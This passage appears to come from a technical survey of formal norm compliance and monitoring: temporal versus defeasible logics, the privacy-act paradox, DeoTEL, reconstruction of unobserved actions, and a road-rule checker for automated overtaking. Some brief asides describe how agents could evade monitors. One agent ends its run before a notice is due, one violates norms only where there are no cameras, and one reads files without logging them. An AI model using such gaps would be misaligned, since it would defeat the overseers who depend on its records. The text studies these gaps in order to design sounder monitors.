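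In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015) use "weak compliance" for agents that may stop running to avoid a violation. One of their norms requires a rescue robot that has entered a room to send the other agents a message before it leaves. If its radio fails inside the room, the robot can comply weakly by shutting down. Strong compliance requires the agent to follow the norms over an infinite trace, so it cannot shut down. They show that some sets of norms make strong compliance impossible, for example because the norms are inconsistent. Their agents also choose each action by looking only at the current state, so an agent can get into a position where every available action violates a norm.

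Run B gets different verdicts under these definitions:

| "Weakly compliant" means | Run B |
|---|---|
| the agent has compensated for every violation | passes |
| at least one possible trace of the process complies | the process passes if it also allows run A |
| the policy neither permits nor forbids the action | the reading fails, because Norm 1 forbids it |
| the agent follows the norms, but may stop to avoid a violation | fails, because the agent read the file |

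The suspension in Norm 1 differs from stopping in van Riemsdijk and colleagues' sense, though the two are easy to confuse. Their agents stop before the first violation, while the agent in run C suspends itself only after two.

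## Can temporal logic state the norms?

The monitor's formulas sorted runs A to D correctly, but a formula can do this without stating the underlying norm. Governatori argues that temporal logic is unsuitable for stating real norms, using the invented privacy act as evidence. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a systematic review of 46 studies, finds that LTL seems to be the most popular language for compliance rules and that researchers still disagree about whether it is appropriate.

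Governatori accepts that temporal logic is good at describing what agents do, but he doubts that it can describe what they ought to do, because agents can violate norms and sometimes compensate for the violation. He says logicians had argued about this before and the matter had settled for a while, but interest in temporal logic then revived, perhaps because of its success in verifying large industrial systems.

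### The verdicts the act requires

With a letter for each relevant fact, the three sections of the act are:

1. Collecting personal information (*A*) is forbidden without a court order (*C*).
2. Destroying the information unread (*B*) is a defence against having collected it illegally.
3. Collecting medical information (*D*) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

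They lead to these verdicts:

| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| *C* | compliant |
| no *C*, but *A* and *B* | weakly compliant |
| no *C*, and *A* without *B* | not compliant |
| no *C*, but *D* | not compliant |
| no *C*, *A* or *D* | compliant |

A case that fits several rows gets the verdict from each. The company in Governatori's example fits the second and fourth rows, so it has compensated for one violation but not the other.

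The legal professionals he consulted agreed about the second violation, but he admits that only a court ruling on norms with the same structure, or an interpretation by an authorized body, could confirm it. He also doesn't report how he chose these people or worded the question. His critics agree that the company broke the law but disagree with him about whether LTL can show it.

### Four formulas and a trace

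To write the act in LTL, Governatori needs temporal formulas for "forbidden" and "permitted". A prohibition is a maintenance obligation, so he writes "*A* is forbidden" as G¬*A*, "*A* never happens". Deontic logic usually defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", which gives ¬G¬*A*. In LTL this is equivalent to F*A*, "*A* happens eventually". So a permission to collect information becomes a statement that the company will eventually collect it. Governatori concedes that this reading is open to objection, but sees no better candidate within LTL.

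The remedy is also hard to express. His first attempt was (G¬*A* ∧ *A*) → G*B*, meant as "if *A* is forbidden and happens anyway, *B* is obligatory". But G¬*A* implies that *A* is false now, so the condition can never be true and the formula never makes *B* obligatory. He therefore adds a temporal version of the reparation operator ⊗. φ ⊗ ψ is true at a step if φ holds from that step on, or if φ fails at that step or a later one and ψ holds at the step where φ fails or at some step after it.

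The court order requires one more change. Without it, G¬*A* and F*A* would contradict each other whenever a company had an order. Governatori removes the conflict by adding "no court order" to the condition of the prohibition. The result is four formulas:

| | Formula | Intended meaning | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*) | without an order, do not collect personal information; failing that, destroy it | much the same |
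| N2 | *C* → F*A* | with an order, the company may collect personal information | with an order, it will collect personal information |
| N3 | G¬*A* → G¬*D* | if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | if it never collects personal information, it never collects medical information |
| N4 | F*A* → F*D* | if it may collect personal information, it may collect medical information | if it will collect personal information, it will collect medical information |

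The company's trace is short. At step 1 it collects both kinds of information (*A* and *D*), at step 2 it destroys the personal information (*B*), and it never has a court order. At step 1 the formulas come out as follows:

- N1 is true, because the company collects the personal information at step 1 and destroys it at step 2.
- N2 is true, because there is no court order.
- N3 is true, because its condition is false: the company does collect personal information.
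- N4 is true, because the company collects both kinds of information.

The company collects nothing after step 1, so all four formulas stay true at every later step. A checker using them would pass the trace even though the company collected medical information illegally.

### Where the translation goes wrong

N3 is wrong because it makes the ban on collecting medical information depend on whether the company *never collects* personal information, while under the act the ban depends on whether collecting personal information is *forbidden*. A company that breaks the ban on collecting personal information therefore makes N3's condition false and escapes the ban on collecting medical information as well.

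The same confusion of "may" with "will" produces other wrong verdicts, which are easy to find by trying the formulas on other companies:

| Company | Under the act | Under N1 to N4 |
|---|---|---|
| no order; collects only medical information | not compliant | fails N3 |
| no order; collects both kinds and destroys the personal information unread | not compliant | passes |
| no order; collects only personal information and destroys it unread | weakly compliant | fails N4 |
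| has an order; collects nothing | compliant | fails N2 |

The formulas therefore reject a company that collected only personal information and destroyed it, but accept one that did the same and also took medical records. Governatori notes in a footnote that N3 and N4 together make F*A* and F*D* equivalent, and calls this side effect harmless for his purpose. That is true if his purpose is only to produce one wrong verdict, but the errors in such simple cases also suggest that the formulas are a poor test of LTL.

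The operator ⊗ has its own weakness, because a single compensated violation is enough to make a ⊗ formula true. Suppose a company collects personal information at step 1, destroys it at step 2, then collects more at step 3 and keeps it. At step 1, ¬*A* ⊗ *B* is true, since one collection was followed by a destruction. Governatori requires the formulas to hold at every step, and N1 is false at step 3, so his check would still catch the second collection. A checker that evaluated N1 only at the start of the run would miss it. If the company collected information at steps 1 and 2 and destroyed only one batch at step 3, neither check would detect the violation, which is the same problem as in run F.

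Switching to a deontic logic might not help. According to *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, and it comes from how such logics treat compensated violations. If a state with a compensated violation still counts as legal, and "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", then the illegal collection is permitted. Governatori conjectures that every logic that defines permission this way has a version of the paradox. If so, the problem is more the definition of permission than the use of temporal operators.

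### The reply of 2016

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, wrote their reply because researchers had begun to cite the privacy act as an argument against using temporal logic for norms in general. In their view, it shows only that one cannot translate "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true", which they find unsurprising. They don't translate the act section by section. They describe the runs that belong to each verdict, using only standard LTL operators:

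- **Fully compliant:** G(*C* ∨ (¬*C* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*D*)). At every step, the company has a court order or collects nothing.
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬*C* ∧ *A*) ∧ G((¬*C* ∧ *A*) → F*B*) ∧ G(¬*C* → ¬*D*). The company illegally collects personal information at least once, destroys personal information at or after each such step, and never collects medical information without an order.
- **Violating:** F(¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F*B*))). At some step without an order, it collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys any afterwards.

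Every run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. On Governatori's trace, *D* is true at step 1 and *C* is not, which makes the third formula true and the other two false. The trace therefore counts as violating, as the lawyers said it should. The formulas also classify the other companies in the table above correctly.

Alechina and colleagues suggest two refinements. "Destroys the information unread" describes a stretch of the run, so ¬read U destroyed, "not read until destroyed", would be more accurate. A real law would also set a time limit for the destruction, whereas F*B* lets the company wait indefinitely. Their second formula also has the problem shown by run F, because one *B* at the end of a run satisfies the obligation for every earlier collection.

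They repeated the reply in a survey article in Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), as part of a broader claim that the main kinds of norms in the literature are conditions on runs. For example, LTL with past operators can express exactly when an agent violates a norm that has a trigger, a content and a deadline. The verdict at each step depends only on the record up to that step. They also propose treating weak compliance as a small violation that deserves a small sanction.

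### Who decides that the court order matters

Section 3 of the act uses the word "permitted", but the three formulas have no counterpart for it. Where the act refers to a permission to collect personal information, the formulas use *C*. Somebody had to read sections 1 and 3 together, notice that only a court order gives that permission, and write the court order into the condition for medical information.

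Governatori had already objected to solutions of this kind. He grants that his example shows a fault in one formalisation, not in LTL itself, and that one could work out which runs are legal and then write formulas to fit them. He calls such an "ex post" analysis useless, for two reasons. People must first determine which norms are in force and which runs violate them, so they have done the legal reasoning before the checker starts. And if the formulas come from the system they are meant to check, the system will always pass.

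His second reason doesn't apply to the reply by Alechina and colleagues. They derived their formulas from the act, not from any company's behaviour, and the trace that satisfied his formulas violates theirs. His first reason is stronger, but how strong depends on how large the rulebook is and how often it changes.

The customer-service agent can show why. Suppose a third norm allows it to look at a customer's payment history only if it is permitted to read her file. As long as a ticket is the only source of permission, the formula is simply

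G(history → ticket)

Now the company adds the ban on reading files under a legal hold. An author who collects permissions by hand has to change this formula to G(history → (ticket ∧ ¬hold)). *Ticket*, *Notice* and *Repair* need a similar change, since each mentions reading without a ticket. If the author forgets one of these changes, the monitor forbids reading a file under a hold but allows the agent to look at the payment history.

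With defeasible rules, the third norm takes two lines:

- *r*₅: ⇒_O ¬history. The agent must not look at the payment history.
- *r*₆: permission to read ⇒_P history. A permission to read the file also permits looking at the history. This rule is stronger than *r*₅.

When the company adds the hold as *r*₄, which defeats the permission from the ticket, the reasoner no longer derives a permission to read. *r*₆ then does not apply, so the ban on looking at the history stays in force. Nobody has to edit or remember *r*₅ or *r*₆.

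A careful author of temporal formulas could define "may read" once and use it in all four, so that a change would take only one edit. But whoever makes the edit must still understand how the hold, the ticket and any later exemption for the lawyers' agents interact, and write the result as one condition. In defeasible logic, the author states only which rule is stronger, and the reasoner works out how the rules interact.

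In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) presented the case against LTL to business process researchers, again with an example in which its verdict conflicts with the legal understanding of the norms. The 2016 reply did not persuade Governatori, who still maintained in the abstract of a talk from 2017 or later that temporal logic either fails to capture some aspects of normative reasoning or produces outcomes that conflict with the legal ones. The reply's formulas produce the legally expected outcome for the privacy act, which refutes the second alternative in that case, but they contain no permissions and so do not refute the first.

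### A comparison on bank loans

In an earlier study, *On the Formal Specification of Regulatory Compliance*, Elgammal, Turetken and colleagues (2011) tested both kinds of language on seven requirements from a bank's loan approval procedure. They tried to write each requirement in LTL, in its branching-time relative CTL, and in Formal Contract Language (FCL), which combines defeasible rules with the operator ⊗.

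LTL and FCL each managed four of the seven, but not the same four. Both could state who may use the credit bureau's service and that different people must carry out two particular checks. They divided the rest as follows:

| Requirement | LTL | FCL |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor checks the customer's credit for loans over one million euros; failing that, staff open a suspense file; failing that, the system notifies the manager and a clerk may do the check | no | yes |
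| The branch manager checks the risks before final approval | yes | no |
| The customer can check the status of her request as often as she likes until the bank notifies her | yes | no |
| The loan starts no earlier than five working days after the bank sends the approval form | only with an extension for real time | yes |
| If someone checks the customer's credit, there is also an activity in which the manager evaluates the risk | no | no |

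CTL could state the last of these. Elgammal and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the requirements, but that temporal logic is better overall for regulatory constraints.

The supervisor's check is the case closest to the dispute. They judge that LTL cannot state it, because LTL has no permissions and its nearest equivalent to ⊗ is an ordinary "or", which ignores the order of the alternatives. That is correct if the formula must show which step is the duty and which are the fallbacks. If it only has to classify runs, a formula like *Repair* could probably do so once each step had its own deadline, since the deadlines would order the alternatives. The two sides often seem to mean different things by "state a norm".

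### DeoTEL: rules inside a temporal logic

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines rules with exceptions and temporal operators in a logic called DeoTEL. DeoTEL is based on answer set programming, in which a person writes rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. A conclusion can hold by default, when no information contradicts it, and be withdrawn when new information arrives. Logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic*, because adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Defeasible logic is also non-monotonic.

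DeoTEL distinguishes between a lack of evidence that something is true and evidence that it is false. It treats a permission as explicit evidence that there is no prohibition, so saying that something is permitted no longer implies that it will happen.

One of the examples adapts Chisholm's puzzle to a pandemic:

- (A) Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until a negative test.
- (B) Anyone who tests positive while in quarantine must report the quarantine before the negative test.
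- (C) Nobody may report being in quarantine while breaking the duty to quarantine.
- (D) Anyone who breaks the duty to quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month.

Soldà and colleagues make duties last with a *repeater*, which renews an obligation at each step until a stopping condition occurs or another rule cancels it. The repeater for (A) makes quarantine obligatory at every step up to and including the negative test, even after a violation. Waiting does not by itself violate a duty to report, so the repeater for (B) makes reporting obligatory only at the step where the person reports or the deadline arrives.

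Consider someone who tests positive, leaves quarantine at the next step and tests negative at the step after that.

| Step | Facts | Obligations derived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tests positive, in quarantine | quarantine | fulfilled |
| 2 | out of quarantine | quarantine; do not report | quarantine violated, so a fine is due by the end of the month |
| 3 | tests negative, still out, does not report | quarantine; report; do not report | quarantine and report violated; "do not report" respected |

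At step 3 the person ought to report and ought not to. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL rejects such a pair only if the trace doesn't show whether the person reported. Once the trace shows this, one of the two obligations has been violated, and DeoTEL allows both. The same principle handles Forrester's gentle murderer. At the step where he kills, the prohibition on killing and the duty to kill gently are both in force, and at every other step only the prohibition is.

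Rules (C) and (D) depend on a *violation*, which DeoTEL defines as an obligation together with the failure to meet it, so being out of quarantine is a violation only when there is a duty to quarantine. Soldà and colleagues illustrate this by adding a rule that permits leaving quarantine during an emergency and making (A) a default that this permission overrides. If an emergency begins at step 2 and lasts through step 3, the person in the table has no duty to quarantine at either step. Leaving is therefore not a violation, and she owes no fine and may report.

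N3 lacked this dependence on what is in force. Soldà and colleagues do not discuss the privacy act, but their operators can state it almost section by section. Collecting personal or medical information is forbidden by default, a court order permits collecting personal information, and any permission to collect personal information is also a permission to collect medical information. Governatori's trace contains no court order, so neither kind of collection is permitted and both bans are in force at step 1. The company breaks both, but only the ban on collecting personal information has a compensating duty, which is to destroy that information.

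They also explain why they do not simply put "it is obligatory that" in front of a temporal formula. If you pay by the end of January, you have also paid by the end of February, March and every later month, so in many logics a duty to meet the January deadline implies a duty to meet each later one. A checker then couldn't count fulfilments or violations sensibly, because paying on time would fulfil countless duties that nobody imposed, and never paying would violate them all.

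### Compiling the reasoning into LTL

Plain LTL is enough for a large part of DeoTEL. Soldà and colleagues define a restricted class of rules, which they say covers all their examples, and translate it into LTL with only a polynomial increase in the size of the rulebook. The translation treats "quarantine is obligatory" as one more fact that can be true or false at each step. It also requires each conclusion to be true exactly when at least one of the rules supporting it applies.

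For the privacy act, the main formulas in a simplified translation of this kind would be:

- G(personal-permitted ↔ *C*)
- G(medical-permitted ↔ personal-permitted)
- G(*D* → medical-permitted)

The first two formulas state what is permitted, and the third requires the company to respect the ban on collecting medical information. Together they imply G(*D* → *C*), which is equivalent to G(¬*C* → ¬*D*), the condition that Alechina and colleagues wrote by hand. If the legislature later gave hospitals permission to collect personal information, a program could add that permission to the right-hand side of the first formula and leave the others unchanged.

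So LTL is expressive enough for the privacy act. It does have limits, and De Giacomo and colleagues turned to a stronger logic because of one of them. The dispute over the act is mainly about whether a person works out which obligations are in force and writes the result into formulas, or a program derives it from the rules.

A person can reliably write two short norms like the customer-service agent's as formulas, and a second person can check the formulas by reading them. Governatori's objection is much more serious for the telecommunications code, which has 176 rules. His own four formulas may be the best evidence for it. He calls them naive but "extremely intuitive", and they give the wrong verdict on three of the four companies above.

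Rules also need a person to interpret the text and decide which duties compensate for which violations, but they can take over the work of combining provisions, which is where N3 went wrong.

A system could therefore derive the obligations from rules, translate the result into LTL and give it to a monitor. Soldà and colleagues name the monitoring of norms as a possible application but report no implementation or experiments. For the full logic, deciding whether a set of DeoTEL formulas has any model is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the rulebook. For the restricted class, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory grows only polynomially.

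## What an incomplete record can settle

The verdicts so far are based on the assumption that the record contains every step of the run and every fact the norms mention. Run E's record is incomplete. The agent reads a file without a ticket at step 2 and logs the reading, then does nothing relevant at step 3, where the record stops.

Run E has already lost strong compliance at step 2, because no later event can remove the reading. Weak compliance depends on what the agent did afterwards. If it didn't read the file again, there are three possibilities:

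| After the record stops | Weakly compliant | Weakly compliant, stricter variant |
|---|---|---|
| the agent sends a notice at step 4 | yes | yes |
| it sends no notice but suspends itself at step 5 | yes | no |
| it does neither | no | no |

Someone watching the run live would know the answer by step 5. An auditor who has only the three recorded states can't choose between the rows, so the correct verdict on weak compliance is "undecided". A monitor would report that *Repair* is temporarily false, which leaves the same possibilities open.

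### If the run ended at step 3

Now suppose that the record is complete and the run itself ended at step 3. There is no step 4 at which the agent could still send a notice, so waiting for more evidence is pointless. But the norms don't say what happens to a duty whose deadline lies beyond the end of the run, and the methods described so far give different answers:

- *Repair* is false, because X requires a next step. If its author had written WX throughout, it would be true.
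- Under Governatori's definitions, the agent has not violated the duty to notify, because the deadline never passed. His definition of "compensated" requires only that the agent did not violate that duty, so the run counts as weakly compliant.
- *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* assumes that the last task of a process meets every deadline. The agent has then violated the duty to notify at step 3. Suspension would be due at the next step, but there is none, so nothing compensates for the missing notice and the run fails.

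The second answer is dangerous, because an agent that can end its own run could read a file and stop before the notice is due. The third seems the better default. The customer still doesn't know that the agent read her file, and somebody at the company should tell her, even if a power cut ended the run and the agent was not at fault.

The assumption about deadlines also matters for maintenance obligations. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* counts such an obligation as satisfied only if its deadline arrives and the agent has complied at every step until then. If the record ended without a deadline, an agent that never read a file would count as violating the prohibition on reading because no ticket ever opened.

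Applying the same assumption to a record that merely breaks off would lead a checker to report that the agent in run E failed to send a notice, when the agent may have sent it one step later. A checker therefore needs a way to distinguish complete records from those that were cut off. In the process models in both works, the last task is always a special "end" task. An agent's record could close with a similar entry, and a record without one would then count as cut off.

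Gaps in the middle of a record need similar care. A dash in the table of runs means somebody recorded the step and nothing relevant happened. If the logging program writes an entry only when something happens, an idle step looks the same as a lost entry. Numbering the entries, or writing one at every step, would distinguish the two.

### Inferring what nobody observed

Sometimes the steps on either side of a gap reveal what happened in it. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, developed a way to infer unobserved actions in groups of agents. In their example, three robots move between six offices, labelled *a* to *f*. The norm forbids a robot to move into an office that another robot occupied at the start of the step. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

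| Robot | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* to *b*, on camera | *b* to *c*, on camera |
| 2 | *d* to *a*, unseen | *a* to *e*, unseen |
| 3 | *e* to *a*, unseen | *a* to *b*, on camera |

The filmed moves alone don't reveal a violation in the first step, but the monitor can detect violations by two of the robots when it also uses their starting positions and the map of which offices the corridors connect.

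Robot 3 started in *e*, and a camera shows it leaving *a* on its second move, so it must have gone from *e* to *a* on its first. Robot 1 was in *a* at the start, so robot 3 broke the norm. Criado and Such call this an *identified* violation, because the monitor knows which action the robot took.

Robot 2 started in *d*, where the corridors lead only to *a* and *e*. Robots 1 and 3 occupied those offices, so robot 2 broke the norm whichever way it went. This is a *discovered* violation. The monitor can detect that a violation occurred but cannot identify which move it was, and in the example it reports the wrong move.

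The second inference assumes that every robot moves at every step. If robot 2 could have stayed in *d*, nothing would follow. The case against robot 3 doesn't need this assumption, because the robot was in one office before the step and another after it.

Criado and Such turn this reasoning into two algorithms. *Full reconstruction* lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the observed actions and the monitor's information about the states before and after. It then keeps only the actions that appear in every combination. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so this works only for small groups. *Approximate reconstruction*, which runs in polynomial time, considers each unobserved agent separately. If only one action fits, the agent must have taken it. If several fit and all of them are forbidden, the monitor has detected a violation. Each action identified may rule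 out others, so the algorithm repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

They tested both monitors in simulations in which robots moved at random for 100 steps. The larger buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the percentage of violations that each monitor detected there.

| Corridors with cameras | Filmed actions only | Approximate, identified | Approximate, discovered |
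|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Full reconstruction was also feasible in buildings with at most ten offices and five robots. With cameras in 40 per cent of the corridors, the filmed actions alone revealed 32 per cent of the violations, while full reconstruction revealed 68 per cent. Approximate reconstruction identified 67 per cent and discovered another 5 per cent.

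Full reconstruction had a clearer advantage in a second set of simulations, which used randomly generated actions and norms, including obligations and actions that several agents had to perform together. In groups of up to five agents, with a 40 per cent chance of observing each action, it found 56 per cent of the violations, compared with 45 per cent for the approximate method and 32 per cent for observed actions alone.

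The gain from reconstruction also depended on how many actions the agents could take. In the larger random scenarios with only two possible actions, the approximate method raised detection from 53 to 98 per cent. With 128 actions, detection rose only from 31 to 39 per cent. This is discouraging for software agents with many tools, because when an agent can act in many ways, a change in the world often has many possible explanations.

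The simulated robots also had no reason to hide their violations. An agent that knew where the cameras were could commit violations only in corridors without cameras, and detection rates would probably be lower than those in the table.

Suppose the record of step 2 is missing from one of the customer-service agent's runs, but the file system shows that somebody opened the customer's file between steps 1 and 3. If no ticket was open and only the agent has access to the file, the agent must have read it without authorisation. If an employee also has access, the monitor can't determine which of them opened it.

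### What an imperfect monitor can guarantee

Criado and Such designed their monitor to be *sound*, meaning that it reports a violation only if there was one. It is not *complete*, since it can miss violations. To stay sound, it applies a norm only when it is certain that the norm's condition holds, and it returns "unknown" whenever the evidence doesn't settle the matter. For a duty to act or refrain at a single step, the possible verdicts are:

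| | The monitor knows that somebody did the action | It knows everybody's actions, and nobody did it | It doesn't know everybody's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | violated | fulfilled | unknown |
| Obligation | fulfilled | violated | unknown |

As long as some actions remain unknown, the monitor can show that agents violated prohibitions or fulfilled obligations, but not that they respected prohibitions or violated obligations. A single observation can prove that an agent took an action, but proving that it did not requires knowledge of everything it did.

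This makes one half of Norm 1 harder to check than the other. An auditor can prove an unauthorised reading from a single entry, but proving that the agent failed to notify the customer takes a complete record of both steps at which it could have done so. Reparation chains consist largely of such duties to act, so a patchy record is more likely to leave a case undecided than to prove that the agent failed to make amends.

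Criado and Such mention two other ways of dealing with unseen actions, both proposed by earlier researchers. One is to add monitors until together they can detect every violation. The other is to replace the norms with approximate ones that the existing monitors can check. But more monitors may be too expensive, and a company can't change the law to fit what its monitors can check.

All of this assumes that the monitor's observations are correct. In their 2018 survey *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith separate research on monitors that make errors from research on accurate monitors with a limited view. Reconstruction belongs to the second group. A false observation can destroy reconstruction's guarantee, because the algorithm may infer further false facts from it. If a camera confused robot 3 with robot 2, the monitor would place the wrong robot in *a* after the first step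 and base its conclusions on that error.

Observations may also be false because somebody benefits from falsifying them. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues describe a purchaser whose finance department must pay a supplier within seven days. If the supplier's report decides whether the money arrived, the supplier can keep quiet and have the purchaser punished even though the purchaser paid. If a message from the finance department counts as proof, the department can send one without paying. They conclude that the parties must agree in advance which observable facts count as fulfilling or violating a norm, and whom they trust to report those facts.

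For the customer-service agent, "notify" could mean that the agent reported sending a notice, that the mail server accepted one or that the customer received it. Only the first depends entirely on the agent's own report. Norm 2 has a more serious problem if the trace comes from the agent's own log, because an agent that reads a file without logging it leaves no record of the reading or the violation. Run D fails only because some other source, such as the file system, recorded the reading.

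### Turning measurements into facts

Even accurate and complete data may not contain the facts that norms mention. A file system can record that a file was read, but no instrument on a car records whether a manoeuvre was "safe". *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, describes a study from 2022 or earlier that had to relate recorded data to terms like this. The study took its rules from the Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009*.

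Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake a vehicle unless she has a clear view of any approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In defeasible logic, it has the same form as the rules about reading with a ticket:

- *r*₁₄₀: ⇒_O ¬overtake. A driver must not overtake.
- *r*₁₄₀ₑ: clear view, can overtake safely ⇒_P overtake. A driver who meets both conditions may overtake. This rule is stronger than *r*₁₄₀.

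The logic is simple, but "clear view" and "safely" are vague. The data came from a driving simulator, which recorded the speed, position, lane and heading of the automated car every 0.05 seconds, along with the road markings, the weather and the other vehicles. Bhuiyan and colleagues turned these numbers into facts in three stages:

1. They stored the data for each timestamp in two *ontologies*, which are structured vocabularies of things and their relations. One describes the car's behaviour and the other its surroundings.
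2. They wrote 694 queries for the overtaking rules. Some only look something up. To decide whether the driver is riding a bicycle, for example, a query asks what type of vehicle it is.
3. For vague terms, they calculated a threshold using methods from traffic research. The program works out a safe distance, for instance, and compares it with the actual one.

A reasoner then uses the resulting facts and the rules to derive whether overtaking is permitted or forbidden at that timestamp. A manoeuvre is legal if the car has permission at every timestamp, and illegal otherwise.

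In the worked example, the automated car passes another vehicle on the right, the usual side in Australia. The manoeuvre lasts 11.1 seconds and has 222 timestamps. At the 118th, 5.9 seconds in, the car doesn't keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle and its permission lapses. The car has permission at the other 221 timestamps, but the whole manoeuvre counts as illegal.

This follows from treating the prohibition as a maintenance obligation, which a single bad state violates. But rule 140 doesn't specify whether the conditions must hold when the driver pulls out or throughout the manoeuvre. Bhuiyan and colleagues chose the second, stricter reading, and under the first the car might have been found compliant.

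The strict reading also makes the verdict sensitive to errors in the data. If a sensor falsely indicated a violation at one timestamp in a thousand, and the errors were independent, a lawful manoeuvre with 222 timestamps would fail about 20 per cent of the time. At one error in a hundred, it would fail about 89 per cent of the time. Real errors often come in clusters, which would lower these figures, but a checker for real cars would probably still have to require that a violation last for several timestamps. The simulator supplied the position of every vehicle, so the study avoided the false positions that affected Waldner and colleagues' robot experiment.

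### Where drivers disagreed with the checker

To test the verdicts, Bhuiyan and colleagues designed eight traffic scenarios with five manoeuvres each. In every scenario, two manoeuvres were clear cases and three were borderline, with values close to the calculated threshold. If the safe distance was 10 metres, a clear case might have a gap of 1 or 20 metres, and a borderline case might have a gap of 9 or 11 metres.

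Thirty-two people with Australian driving licences watched simulator videos of the manoeuvres and judged whether each was legal. If they thought a manoeuvre was illegal, they had to give a reason. Eight were driving instructors, who judged 20 manoeuvres each, and the other 24 judged ten each. Some participants may have learned to drive in another state, but this should matter little because the Queensland Government wrote the regulation to be substantially uniform with road rules elsewhere in Australia. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

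| | Judgements | Disagreed with the checker | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or illegal, clear cases | 160 | 27 | 83% |
| Legal or illegal, borderline cases | 240 | 95 | 60% |
| Reason for illegality, clear cases | 67 | 10 | 85% |
| Reason for illegality, borderline cases | 89 | 35 | 61% |

Agreement of 60 per cent is not much better than the roughly 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Bhuiyan and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the borderline cases were indeed borderline. They attribute the disagreements with the checker to the participants, some of whom overlooked important factors or didn't know the rules. Several participants, including instructors, called one manoeuvre illegal because the car overtook on the left, although Queensland allows this. The videos were also hard to judge because they showed three views at once and each participant saw them only twice.

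These explanations are plausible, but they weaken the test, because if the participants' judgements are too unreliable to count against the checker, their agreement can't count for much in its favour. No court or panel of traffic lawyers gave an independent verdict on the 40 manoeuvres. The totals also don't show whether the participants agreed with each other. If nearly everyone judged a borderline manoeuvre legal and the checker called it illegal, the threshold is probably in the wrong place. If the participants split evenly, the word "safe" may have no settled meaning at that distance.

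The study therefore supports the method for clear cases more than it supports any particular threshold. A checker has to turn "safe" into true or false before it can apply the rules. The threshold then decides cases on which ordinary drivers disagree, much as the meaning of "in" decided many of Waldner and colleagues' episodes.

One remedy would be to treat a fact as neither true nor false within a band around its threshold. With a safe distance of 10 metres, for example, a gap between 8 and 12 metres could count as unclear. The checker would then return "unknown" for any verdict that depends on an unclear fact, as Criado and Such's monitor does for unseen actions, and a person would decide those cases.

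### The cost of checking

Once the facts are available, checking a single finished trace takes little computation, because the program goes through the states only once. If an obligation's trigger occurs again before the deadline, the same obligation is in force for two overlapping periods. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* proves that the checker needs to examine only one of them. For an achievement obligation, this is the later period, because an action that fulfils the obligation there also falls within the earlier one. For a maintenance obligation, it is the earlier period, because it covers the later one. This saves work, but it also means that one action can fulfil several duties, which was the problem with the single notice in run F.

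Checking every possible run of a process is much harder when the obligation contains a propositional formula. For example, a process might first decide whether to encrypt a file and then whether to connect to the internet, with the single obligation to keep "encrypted or offline" true throughout. Of the four possible runs, only the one that leaves the file unencrypted and then connects violates the obligation. Neither decision is a violation by itself, so the checker has to consider them together.

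*Proving Regulatory Compliance* uses the same idea to prove that the problem is coNP-complete. The proof starts from a problem already known to be coNP-complete, which is to decide whether a propositional formula φ is a *tautology*, true whatever the truth values of its letters. It then translates this problem into a question about compliance:

1. Build a process whose first task makes every letter in φ true.
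2. For each letter, add a decision between a task that leaves it true and a task that makes it false.
3. Impose one obligation, to keep φ true at every step.

Each route through the process ends with a different assignment of truth values, and together the routes cover every assignment. Every run therefore complies exactly when φ is a tautology. A fast way to check whether every run complies would also be a fast way to recognise tautologies, and nobody knows one that works for all formulas. If φ has 50 letters, the process has about a hundred tasks and more than a quadrillion routes.

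The number of routes is only part of the explanation, because the restricted class in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* also allows processes with exponentially many routes, yet a program can check them in polynomial time. These processes have no loops and consist of neatly nested blocks, and each trigger, content and deadline must be a single fact or its negation. If the obligation is simply to keep the file encrypted, the checker only has to look for a route with a task that removes the encryption, and can ignore the decision about the internet. For conditional obligations, it looks for a few tasks in a certain order, such as one that triggers the duty followed by one that brings the deadline, with no task in between that fulfils the duty. It does this for each small block and combines the results into larger blocks until it has covered the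 process.

*Proving Regulatory Compliance* collects the known results for such processes, including those for the easier-sounding question of whether at least one run complies.

| Obligations | Do all runs comply? Single facts | Do all runs comply? Formulas | Does any run comply? Single facts | Does any run comply? Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, unconditional | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
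| several, unconditional | polynomial | coNP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| one, conditional | polynomial | coNP-complete | open | NP-complete |
| several, conditional | polynomial | coNP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

With several obligations about single facts, finding one compliant run can be harder than showing that all runs comply. The checker can show that all runs comply by taking the obligations one at a time. But a single compliant run has to satisfy all of them together, and a choice that satisfies one obligation may violate another.

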